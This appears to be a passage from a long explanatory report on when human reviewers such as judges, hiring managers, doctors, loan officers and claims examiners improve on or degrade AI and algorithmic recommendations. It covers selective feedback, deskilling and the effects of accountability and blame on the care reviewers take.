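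Strong and weak judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. They apparently differed in how they handled information the algorithm did not use. Weak judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. In a survey, weak judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while strong judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

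Private information therefore helped only the judges who could tell which facts mattered. These judges also had little chance to gather more. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which tended to last less than five minutes.

### Hiring managers, teacher screeners and radiologists

Managers who overrule hiring tests seem to have the same difficulty. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that introduced an online test for jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Workers hired using it stayed longer, which matters to these firms because their median worker leaves after 99 days.

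The firms' 445 managers could still hire whomever they liked. On average they made 22% of the exceptions open to them, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was not hired. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Employment was 6% to 7% shorter when the exception rate was one standard deviation higher.

This is a correlation, and managers may not have overruled the test in some of the cases counted as exceptions. The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have overruled it. Hoffman and colleagues therefore also looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the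 yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is uncertain. Where the researchers had data on output per hour, they found no sign that managers were accepting shorter employment in exchange for higher output.

*Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence* describes a newer trial with a starker result, run at the nonprofit Lead for Ghana. Researchers gave some evaluators of teaching applications GPT-4's scores, with or without an explanation, and had GPT-4 screen other applications alone. Awuah and colleagues report that full automation raised hiring success by 11 percentage points, or 73%, over human screening, which implies a rise from about 15% to 26%. Evaluators who had the AI's advice did no better than those without it, and were no faster, because they systematically disregarded it. They thought the AI couldn't tell which signals pointed to a good teacher. They were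 judging the same applications as the AI, so they presumably had little information that it lacked.

Radiologists gain little from AI even though they have useful information the AI lacks, such as the patient's history. Agarwal and colleagues tested 227 radiologists on past chest X-rays with an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them, as measured by agreement with five experienced specialists. Seeing the AI's predictions helped when those predictions were confident but hurt when they were uncertain, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

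Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, depending on the AI's prediction. In the cases they handle alone, radiologists could still use their knowledge of the patient without the AI's advice distracting them. Few researchers have tested such a division of labor. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned parts of the work to people and AI in advance, and the average gain across them could easily be due to chance.

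### Overrides that serve another purpose

People sometimes reject a recommendation because they don't want to act on it. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys with 242 experienced managers. Each manager evaluated a hypothetical employee and could use an algorithm's rating, which was randomly set high or low. About 60% used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, and about 42% when it recommended a low one. Their reluctance was associated with worry about damaging the relationship with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was flawed.

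Such overrides bias ratings upward, unlike random mistakes, which make some ratings too high and others too low. An employer could check whether managers reject low recommendations more often than high ones, though that might also mean the algorithm is too harsh.

Letting managers adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating, although a similar freedom had made people more willing to use the forecasting algorithm in Dietvorst's experiments. Letting managers change how the algorithm weighed different kinds of customer feedback raised the use of low ratings to 63%, and the managers felt they understood the algorithm better. However, the employee in the experiment was invented, so the managers would never have to face the person they rated.

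In other cases the reviewer has a legitimate goal that the algorithm leaves out. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a risk score that Virginia introduced statewide in 2002 to recommend alternatives to jail or prison for the lowest-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Defendants just inside the low-risk cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just outside it, so the score did influence judges. But fewer than half of those recommended for an alternative received one, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

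One reason was that judges kept showing leniency to young defendants. Age is among the best predictors of crime, so the tool gave young people high scores, but courts have long given them lighter sentences because judges consider them less culpable. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and that it would have raised it by 15 points if judges had always followed the tool. In the version they published in 2024, they found that always following it would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

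These overrides look like errors if the only aim is to prevent crime, but a judge who also cares about culpability would call them correct. The loan-approval experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* is similar. Participants overrode profitable recommendations more often after learning that the AI penalized non-White or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they tended to avoid the explanations that would have revealed the penalty.

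Personal interests can also make people follow an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to accept recommendations to detain just before the vote. They returned to normal shortly afterward, and misconduct rates hardly changed. A count of overrides would have made it look as if these judges had come to trust the algorithm.

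### Where discretion paid off

Human discretion has produced some of its better results in lending. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 small-business loans that a company in Zhejiang, China, approved in 2024. An AI model recommended whether to lend and on what terms, and loan officers could change any of its recommendations. The officers lent more, for longer and at lower interest rates than the AI recommended. Their terms earned an estimated 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with 12,109 on the AI's terms, and were more profitable for 57% of the loans.

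Across all loans, the officers added an average of 0.21% of the loan amount, but their contribution varied widely. The study links it to private information, private motives and errors of judgment. The table shows how much higher or lower it was in particular circumstances.

| Circumstance | Likely source | Change in added profit, as % of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted family support for the borrower | Private information | +0.46 |
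| Officer noted a lawsuit or unusual cash flows | Private information | +0.44 |
| Officer decided during the busiest hours | Noise from fatigue | −0.23 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | Misjudgment where the AI has an advantage | −1.47 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | Private motive | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower shared a hometown | Private motive | −1.00 |

These figures are less reliable than they look. Nobody made the loans on the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues had to assume, among other things, that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on those terms. They also had no outcome data for the applicants the company turned down. Some of the associations weaken under a different assumption about how much customers would have borrowed.

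In July 2024 the company began judging officers on their default rates as well as on the number of loans they approved. The hometown penalty then shrank from 1.57% of the loan to 0.31%, and notes about family support became more valuable. But the penalties for busy hours and for falling behind colleagues grew. There was no comparison group, so other changes that year may have contributed. The result still suggests that better incentives can reduce favoritism without helping tired or hurried reviewers.

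Randomized studies also give some support to lenders' discretion. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave half of a large group of lenders a slider for adjusting machine-generated credit scores, and the results were consistent with discretion improving loan decisions. In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), a field experiment varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation.

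In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that seeing these factors helped evaluators choose the right cases to override, though they did not override much more often. They did best when they overrode recommendations whose stated reasons contradicted each other. Their corrections spared some good borrowers from rejection without significantly increasing risky approvals. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the recommendations too often.

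Explanations made no detectable difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, but they may have helped here because the evaluators could check the stated reasons against the application. Lu and Zhang similarly found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that evaluators at an Asian microloan company improved markedly when they had both explanations and a lot of information about the applicant.

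Discretion has worked best when reviewers had relevant facts that the system lacked and departed from its advice only for a specific reason. It also helped if they had nothing to gain from a worse decision. Useful facts alone aren't enough, since the radiologists had the patient's history and still combined it badly with the AI's prediction.

Average results can also hide skilled reviewers. About six of the 62 judges in the bail study did better than the algorithm, and abolishing overrides would have prevented them from correcting it. Hoffman likewise says in Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution* that not every manager who made frequent exceptions got poor results. It would make sense to leave discretion to the people who use it well.

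People who override well are hard to identify. The best bail judges resembled their colleagues in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Their override rates didn't distinguish them either. Without using the near-random assignment of cases, Angelova and colleagues could say only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on what the detained defendants would have done if released. To learn which examiners to trust with overrides, an insurer would have to assign claims at random and find out whether the denied ones had been valid.

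## What reviewers can learn about a system's errors

Reviewers could learn when to trust an AI from the outcomes of its past recommendations, but often they never see those outcomes, or see them for only some decisions.

### Errors that stay hidden

Selective feedback, the problem that made the bail judges hard to evaluate, also limits what an organization can learn about its own AI. Suppose an AI screens 1,000 job applicants, accepting 600 and rejecting 400:

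| AI's decision | Would succeed | Would fail | AI errors | Errors the employer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 600 | 510 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Reject 400 | 60 | 340 | 60 | 0 |

The AI made 150 errors, but the employer sees only the 90 bad hires. It knows that 15% of the people it hired failed, but it can't tell whether the AI wrongly rejected 60 good applicants or 200.

Visible errors can fall while total errors rise. Suppose the employer makes the AI stricter, and it rejects another 100 applicants, of whom 30 would have failed and 70 would have succeeded. The employer now sees 60 failures instead of 90, which looks like progress, but total errors have risen from 150 to 190.

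Overriding an AI's decision changes which outcomes reviewers see. A recruiter who hires someone the AI rejected will find out whether that was wise, but one who turns down someone the AI accepted won't, and could go on making the same mistake for years.

Which errors stay hidden depends on the business. When customers bring cars back, a carmaker learns about the bad parts its inspectors passed, but not about the good parts they scrapped. A health insurer may learn that it wrongly denied a claim only if the patient appeals.

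### How a reviewer can stay wrong

Selective feedback can keep even a careful reviewer from learning whether an AI is any good. De Véricourt and Gurkan show this with a mathematical model in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, using the example of a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy.

For each patient, the doctor has their own opinion and a machine's recommendation. They know how accurate their own opinions are, but not whether the machine is better or worse. They perform a biopsy if the chance of disease, given both opinions and their current trust in the machine, is high enough. A biopsy reveals whether the patient has the disease. Without one, the doctor doesn't find out, and their view of the machine stays the same.

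After each biopsy, the doctor updates the odds that the machine is the better kind:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this recommendation from a better machine) / (chance of this recommendation from a worse machine)

Both chances take into account whether the patient turned out to be sick. What the doctor can learn depends on whose opinion they follow when the two conflict:

| Doctor's trust in the machine | Performs a biopsy when | Machine errors the doctor can discover |
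|---|---|---|
| High | The machine recommends it | False alarms only |
| Low | The doctor's own opinion favors it | False alarms and misses, among patients the doctor suspects are sick |

At intermediate levels of trust, the doctor performs a biopsy either when both opinions favor it or when at least one does, depending on how accurate each opinion is and on the threshold for acting.

To see how this goes wrong, suppose the doctor is right about 80% of patients, while a better machine would be right about 90% and a worse one about 70%. Each is equally accurate for sick and healthy patients. The doctor performs a biopsy whenever a patient's chance of disease is at least the clinic's average.

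Suppose that 10% of patients are sick and the machine is the better kind. A doctor who follows it for 100 patients will do 18 biopsies on average, nine on sick patients and nine on healthy ones. Each correct alarm multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Each false alarm divides those odds by three, because a worse machine would make three times as many. After nine of each, the doctor has very little trust left in the machine.

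The doctor has overlooked the patients the machine didn't flag. A worse machine would have flagged 34 patients instead of 18, so the small number of flags is evidence that this machine is good.

After losing trust in the machine, the doctor goes back to following their own opinion. They now biopsy some patients against the machine's advice and find that it was usually right. Their trust recovers and they start following the machine again, until false alarms reduce their trust once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the disease is rare enough. With the accuracies above, their formula gives a threshold of about 33% of patients.

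Doctors can make the opposite mistake when the disease is common. Suppose that 80% of patients are sick and the machine is the worse kind. Among 100 patients, it raises 56 correct alarms and six false ones, and it misses 24 sick people. A doctor who follows the machine sees the 56 successes and six failures but none of the misses, so their trust grows, and they may become permanently convinced that the machine is better than they are. This can happen when more than about 65% of patients are sick, though a doctor who loses trust early may instead learn the truth.

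De Véricourt says in ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) that mistrust may therefore not be the only reason people keep overriding algorithms. Mistrust still matters in the model. Doctors who give extra weight to the machine's mistakes are less likely to accept a worse machine, but if they exaggerate the mistakes enough, they permanently reject a better one.

The doctor learns the truth if they see the outcome for every patient, or if they properly count the evidence from patients who had no biopsy, such as how rarely the machine raises an alarm. In the rare-disease example, even giving that evidence a little under half its proper weight is enough.

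This is a theoretical result, and real doctors don't update their beliefs by formula. The model also assumes the machine never changes, but a software update could make much of what a reviewer has learned out of date.

*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) finds a related problem in decisions about amounts, such as how much work to delegate to AI. A manager has to try different amounts to learn what more delegation would achieve. But a manager who adjusts only slightly after each result produces too little variation to learn from, and can settle near the wrong amount. Outside data or compulsory experiments could prevent this.

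### Which feedback changes reliance

In experiments, feedback has made people more willing to use an algorithm that outperforms them. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 143 students predicted whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. They could make their own forecast or use an algorithm's, and they earned 50 cents for each correct forecast. The algorithm was right 70% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time.

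The students knew the algorithm's accuracy from the start, but they used it for only 25.2% of forecasts in the first five rounds. After every round, they saw how the price had changed, how much they had earned and how much they would have earned by always using the algorithm. In the last five rounds, they used it for 51.1% of forecasts.

Most of the change in students' use of the algorithm came in the first 20 rounds. In the last five rounds, 79 students used the algorithm more than in the first five, 17 used it less and 47 used it equally often. Every student got feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of practice or boredom.

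Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, had a comparison group. They recruited 754 people online to play managers, who chose the better of two workers in 20 pairs. The workers were other participants who had done puzzles and counting tasks. The managers then decided whether their pay would depend on their own choices or an algorithm's. On average, the algorithm chose correctly 67% of the time and the managers 56%.

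| What managers learned before deciding | Share who delegated to the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Only a basic description of the algorithm | 34.1% |
| Also how many of their own 20 choices were correct, and whether they had been overconfident | 49.8% |
| Also the formula the algorithm used | No significant change from the first group |

The increase came from managers who stood to gain by delegating. They had learned nothing new about the algorithm, so they changed their minds because they found out how often they themselves were wrong. About half of the managers who got this feedback still made the decisions themselves. This was reasonable for some of them, since they chose better than average.

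The evidence is strongest for showing people their own record. Filiz's students saw both their own record and the AI's, and the result was encouraging but less conclusive. Showing people the AI's mistakes can backfire, as it did in Dietvorst's experiments, even when participants had also seen that a human did worse.

People don't always react badly to an algorithm's mistakes. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller followed 87 people through a series of forecasts in which a generally good algorithm gave some bad advice, and the results did not confirm algorithm aversion. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic* (2025) reports that showing people how accurate human and algorithmic forecasts had been could eliminate the effects of feedback on their preferences between the two.

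These experiments mostly tested whether people would use a good algorithm. A claims examiner must also work out which of the AI's recommendations are wrong, and a monthly report on its overall accuracy wouldn't help with that. The examiner would need to see individual mistakes and learn which signs revealed them.

People may also need experience with a task before they can judge how well an AI does it. In a stock-forecasting experiment by Tse, Hanaki and Mao (*Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*), participants with little experience of the task relied about equally on good and poor algorithms.

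Accurate feedback can also make people check less. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes a model of how people decide whether to check an AI's verdicts. In the model, a warning that the AI makes mistakes has less effect as people see more correct verdicts. Someone who works with a very accurate AI may therefore need reminders that it can fail, such as known errors planted among the real cases.

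### Losing the skill to check

Even good feedback won't help reviewers who can no longer judge a case for themselves. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had learned their job before the county introduced its risk score, but people who work with AI for long enough might lose such skills, and new staff might never acquire them.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues looked at records from four Polish centers that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. All 19 doctors were experienced.

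| Colonoscopies without AI | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI was in routine use | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI was in routine use | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, so doctors try to find and remove them. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after adjustment for other factors.

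This result is worrying, but it doesn't prove that AI made the doctors worse. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI, and the patients examined without it may have differed between the two periods. The season or some other change at the centers could also have contributed. The study covered only the first three months after the centers introduced AI, so it can't show whether the decline would last.

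It also measured how well doctors find growths without AI, not how well they notice the AI's mistakes. The two skills probably overlap, since a doctor has to find any growth the AI misses. But a doctor could get worse at searching the whole screen and still be good at rejecting false alarms.

Patients may still be better off with AI. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, randomized trials consistently find that doctors detect more adenomas when they use AI. If doctors lost skill, it would matter mainly when the AI is unavailable or misses something. The review describes skill loss as a possibility supported by recent evidence, and finds no consensus on how doctors and AI should work together.

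AI may also help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI with others who had trained conventionally. Those trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

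Both findings could be right, because an AI that marks growths gives trainees immediate examples of what to look for, while experts who already know may search less carefully. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial that included doctors with different levels of experience.

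The design of the work may matter as much as experience. *Verification Learning Theory* distinguishes tasks that people can finish by accepting the AI's verdict from tasks that they can't answer correctly without examining the evidence. In the second kind, people have to check no matter how reliable the AI seems, so they keep practicing. For example, an insurer could ask examiners to identify the treatment a bill covers before approving it.

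### Ford's experienced engineers

Organizations can also lose reviewing skill when experienced people leave. In June 2026, Ford said it had relied too heavily on AI for quality control and had spent three years hiring 350 veteran engineers to fix the resulting problems (Cabili, 2026, *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails*). Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had wrongly believed it could produce a high-quality product just by giving its design requirements to an AI. Many of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before the company could use their knowledge.

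Some headlines went further than the executives did in Cabili's report. Tom's Guide ran *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, and Ziegler's *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (2026) also reported that Ford had laid the engineers off for AI. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) connected the hiring to earlier job cuts. The executives admitted to expecting too much of AI and losing expertise, which is different from dismissing 350 engineers so that AI could do their jobs.

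Ford kept using AI while the engineers inspected cars, led troubleshooting sessions, mentored junior employees and rebuilt the AI tools to flag defects before parts reached the assembly line.

Ford came first among mainstream brands in JD Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality, up from tenth the year before. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said lower warranty and recall costs had saved hundreds of millions of dollars.

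The engineers plausibly contributed to this, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Ford hired them over three years, while its ranking jumped in one, and a ranking also depends on how well competitors do. Farley's figure covers the whole fall in warranty and recall costs, whatever caused it. There was no comparison with similar Ford products the engineers hadn't worked on. Even if they caused most of the improvement, it could have come from their own checks, the people they trained or the better AI they helped build. The claim that AI caused the earlier problems also rests on the executives' account.

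## How blame and responsibility change the care people take

Reviewers who can spot an AI's errors still need a reason to look for them. Organizations often try to provide one by making a named person answerable for each decision. This can make people check more closely, but it can also lead them to override the AI needlessly or pass cases to someone else.

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people have to justify how they decided, from outcome accountability, where others judge them on the result. To hold a claims examiner accountable for process, an insurer might ask which records supported a denial. It might instead hold the examiner accountable for outcomes by cutting their bonus whenever a patient wins an appeal.

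### What people have to answer for

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability can improve judgment, worsen it or leave it unchanged. It encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed and cares more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular result. People who know what their audience wants tend to provide it, and people who have already decided tend to defend their decision. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

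Workplaces rarely meet these conditions, because employees usually know what their managers want. *Do the Right Thing* tested advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could push them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. An examiner whose manager wants fewer payouts could react the same way.

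In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, using the simulated flight task from their earlier study. Skitka's *Automation* gives figures from that earlier study, which did not vary accountability. The computer aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so knowing that it made mistakes was not enough to make them check it.

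In the 2000 experiment, students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who were not accountable. Those who had to answer for their response speed or their performance on a separate tracking task did not show the same improvement. People apparently took more care over whatever they expected to explain. An insurer that questions examiners only about how many claims they finish shouldn't expect them to check the AI's recommendations more closely.

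The results for professionals are weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights, and making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible.

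Telling people that they are responsible also did little in *Check the box!*, an experiment in which 93 people used an AI-based system to select job candidates. In the first task, people told they were responsible spent an average of 55 seconds on the more detailed information and people warned about system errors spent 74 seconds, compared with 48 seconds for people told neither. Times varied so much within each group that these averages are only suggestive.

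*Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* reports two larger experiments on bias toward attractive applicants. Holding people accountable had almost no effect on the bias or on their ability to pick the better applicants. Making them wait before deciding improved that ability by 0.21 and 0.33 standard deviations. The experiments didn't involve AI, but they suggest that employers may gain more from making reviewers wait than from holding them accountable.

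Most laboratory research favors process accountability, but Patil, Vieider and Tetlock warn in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that this research has blind spots. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand randomly assigned participants, however, forecasters held accountable for their results became more accurate than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The forecasters held accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

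Unlike the forecasters, claims examiners often don't find out whether they were right. If wrongful denials come to light only when patients appeal, judging examiners on outcomes punishes them just for the errors that happen to surface. For this kind of work, it is more practical to ask examiners how they reached a decision, as long as that doesn't become another form to fill in.

Outcome accountability also gets more expensive as AI improves. Research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, finds that more reliable AI can make it harder and costlier to motivate people to oversee it. Suppose that checking a claim costs an examiner $2 worth of effort and always reveals any error. If the AI is wrong on 5% of claims, checking is worth the effort only if the penalty for missing an error is at least $40. If the AI is wrong on 0.5%, the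 penalty has to be at least $400. Few employers could impose a penalty that large, and an examiner facing it might start rejecting anything doubtful.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* adds that small differences in how well people can check AI output may lead to very different behavior. In its model, workers who check well benefit from AI, while slightly weaker checkers may rationally delegate too much and stop checking. An employer that applies the same penalty to both groups could therefore get careful review from one group and almost none from the other.

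There is also little evidence on how long any benefit lasts. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found few studies of accountability in work with automation, and most accountability experiments appear to have been short. An examiner who takes care in the first week because a supervisor may ask questions could well have stopped taking care by the tenth week.

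### Why experts override to protect themselves

Accountability can also make people reject good advice. In 2022, Allen and Choudhury reported an experiment in which IT support workers at a company solved problems both by hand and with an algorithmic tool. Only moderately experienced workers did significantly better with the tool. Beginners lacked the knowledge to use it well, and the most experienced workers, who were best able to spot its bad suggestions, also rejected good ones.

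Interviews suggested that the most experienced workers felt more accountable for any unintended consequences of following the tool. Experts can explain the reasoning behind their own mistakes, but when they follow a mistaken algorithm, they have to answer for reasoning that somebody else built and that may be impossible to inspect. Rejecting the advice can therefore be safer for the expert even when it is worse for the company.

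People may also override an algorithm to look competent. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models this without assuming that anyone dislikes algorithms or misjudges their accuracy. In the model, a worker with a private opinion sees an algorithm's forecast, then predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. Half the workers are highly skilled, meaning their opinions are more accurate than the algorithm's forecast, and the other half's opinions are less accurate. Workers know their own skill, but the manager doesn't. The manager sees both forecasts and then the outcome, and the worker wants to seem highly skilled.

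The company would do best if low-skilled workers always followed the algorithm and highly skilled workers always gave their own opinion. But then any override would prove that a worker was highly skilled, so low-skilled workers would start overriding the algorithm too, and the arrangement would fail.

As more low-skilled workers override the algorithm, an override becomes weaker evidence of skill. Overriding is also risky for these workers, because they are usually wrong when they disagree with the algorithm, and a wrong forecast makes them look worse. Eventually, overriding does no more for their reputation than following the algorithm, so they override it only some of the time when they disagree.

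If low-skilled workers are right with probability *L*, highly skilled workers with probability *H* and the algorithm with probability *A*, and low-skilled workers follow the algorithm in a share *g* of disagreements, the average accuracy of the forecasts is

½ [*H* + *gA* + (1 − *g*)*L*]

The first row below is Weitzner's own example, and the second applies the model to a case with larger differences in skill.

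| Accuracy of low-skilled, algorithm, highly skilled | Share of disagreements in which low-skilled workers override | Accuracy of workers with the algorithm | Algorithm alone | Best possible use of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 60%, 62% | 98.5% | 58.5% | 60% | 61% |
| 60%, 80%, 90% | 55% | 79.5% | 80% | 85% |

In both cases the company would get better forecasts from the algorithm alone, even though half its workers forecast better than the algorithm. In the first, the algorithm hardly changes anyone's forecast, because the three levels of skill are so close that overriding it carries little risk.

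Weitzner notes that this pattern resembles the behavior of bail judges who overrode an algorithm and mostly did worse, though simple mistakes could also explain their results. He also cites evidence that patients give lower ratings to doctors who use computerized recommendations, so the fear of looking less competent may be justified.

The model best fits important decisions that are not too frequent, such as cash-flow forecasts. When an employee makes many decisions and their outcomes are visible, the employer soon learns who is skilled, so employees gain less from appearing independent. Hiding the algorithm's forecast from the manager would remove this motive entirely, but Weitzner points out that it would also make it harder for the company to learn which workers are skilled. The model also suggests that it is risky to treat frequent overrides as proof of diligent review, since employees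 could override the algorithm just to appear diligent.

### Who gets the blame when a machine is involved

Blame can also encourage people to hand decisions to a machine. In a laboratory experiment published in 2022, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl let participants punish decision-makers who had delegated a task that could harm someone else. Decision-makers escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated to a machine than to another person. This gives managers a reason to hand unpopular decisions to a machine, though the experiment can't show how often they do it for that reason.

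In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings describes how a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that makes its users feel less responsible for the harm their decisions cause, especially if they regard the computer as a legitimate authority. An examiner who would hesitate to deny a sick person's claim may find it easier to click on a computer's recommendation to deny it.

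But the person working with the machine can also get too much of the blame. In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish called this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to Elish, the nearest human operator in an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. They mishandled the plane and it stalled. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes, but argues that an account centered on pilot error overlooks how the automation had shaped both their skills and the situation it left them in.

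An examiner who must sign denials without the time or authority to check them is in a similar position, and has good reason to focus on keeping records that look defensible. The same problem can arise when a law gives reviewers duties or a software company requires an engineer to sign off on code.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) supports part of Elish's argument. It finds that pairing an employee with AI can make the employee seem mainly responsible, and warns that this could lead to scapegoating or burnout. This appears to conflict with Feier's result, but Feier's participants judged someone who had handed a decision over. An employee who works alongside an AI still takes part in the decision, and may seem like the only one in the team who could have chosen differently.

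### When a machine checks the umpire

Tennis offers a rare field study of people who know that a machine may expose their mistakes. In the 2000s, top tournaments began letting players challenge umpires' calls, with the Hawk-Eye camera system deciding whether the ball had landed in or out. Here the AI reviews the human, while in most cases in this field the human reviews the AI. Almog, Gauriot, Page and Martin (2024) could compare umpires' calls before and after the change because the cameras were already tracking the ball before challenges were allowed.

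Umpires made fewer mistakes overall once players could challenge their calls, so the threat of correction seems to have made them more attentive. They also began calling more balls in, so they were less likely to call a good ball out but more likely to call an out ball in. On serves very close to the line, they made more mistakes than before.

Wrongly calling a ball out is more embarrassing for an umpire than wrongly calling it in. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, and a successful challenge then shows the stadium that the umpire interrupted play by mistake. After a wrong "in" call, the players usually keep going. Almog and colleagues estimate that umpires cared 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out once they were under electronic review. That figure depends on their model of how umpires divide their attention, so it is less certain than the shift in calls.

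Exposure could shift errors in the same way in an office. If patients can appeal denials but nobody reexamines approvals, an examiner can avoid embarrassment by approving doubtful claims. Successful appeals would become rarer, but the insurer would have to check a random sample of approvals to find out whether its examiners had improved.

### Putting AI on the organization chart

What a company calls its AI may also affect who feels responsible for the AI's work. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at the Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that 31% said their organization presented AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said it listed AI agents on its organization or work charts.

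The researchers then ran an experiment that produced 813 usable responses. Each participant had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors planted on purpose. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups and attributed the same documents to an AI tool in one group, an AI employee named ALEX-3 in another and a human employee named Alex in the third.

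On average, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The widely reported effects appeared only among managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their organization charts. In this group, managers who thought an AI employee had written the documents scored 16% lower on review accuracy than those who thought an AI tool had. They were also 44% more likely to request another review when doing so could cost them money. They assigned about 9 percentage points less responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI.

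Several accounts of this study overstate its findings. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors, without mentioning that this applied to a subgroup. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also presents the effects as general. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* mentions the subgroup, but adds that only work attributed to a human got careful scrutiny. But managers who thought a human had written the documents were not detectably more accurate than those who thought an AI tool had.

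The subgroup result deserves some caution. If 23% of the 813 participants worked at firms with AI on their charts, the subgroup had about 190 people, or just over 60 per label. The researchers assigned labels to participants at random, but they couldn't randomly assign where participants worked. Something else about those firms could therefore explain why their managers reacted to the label.

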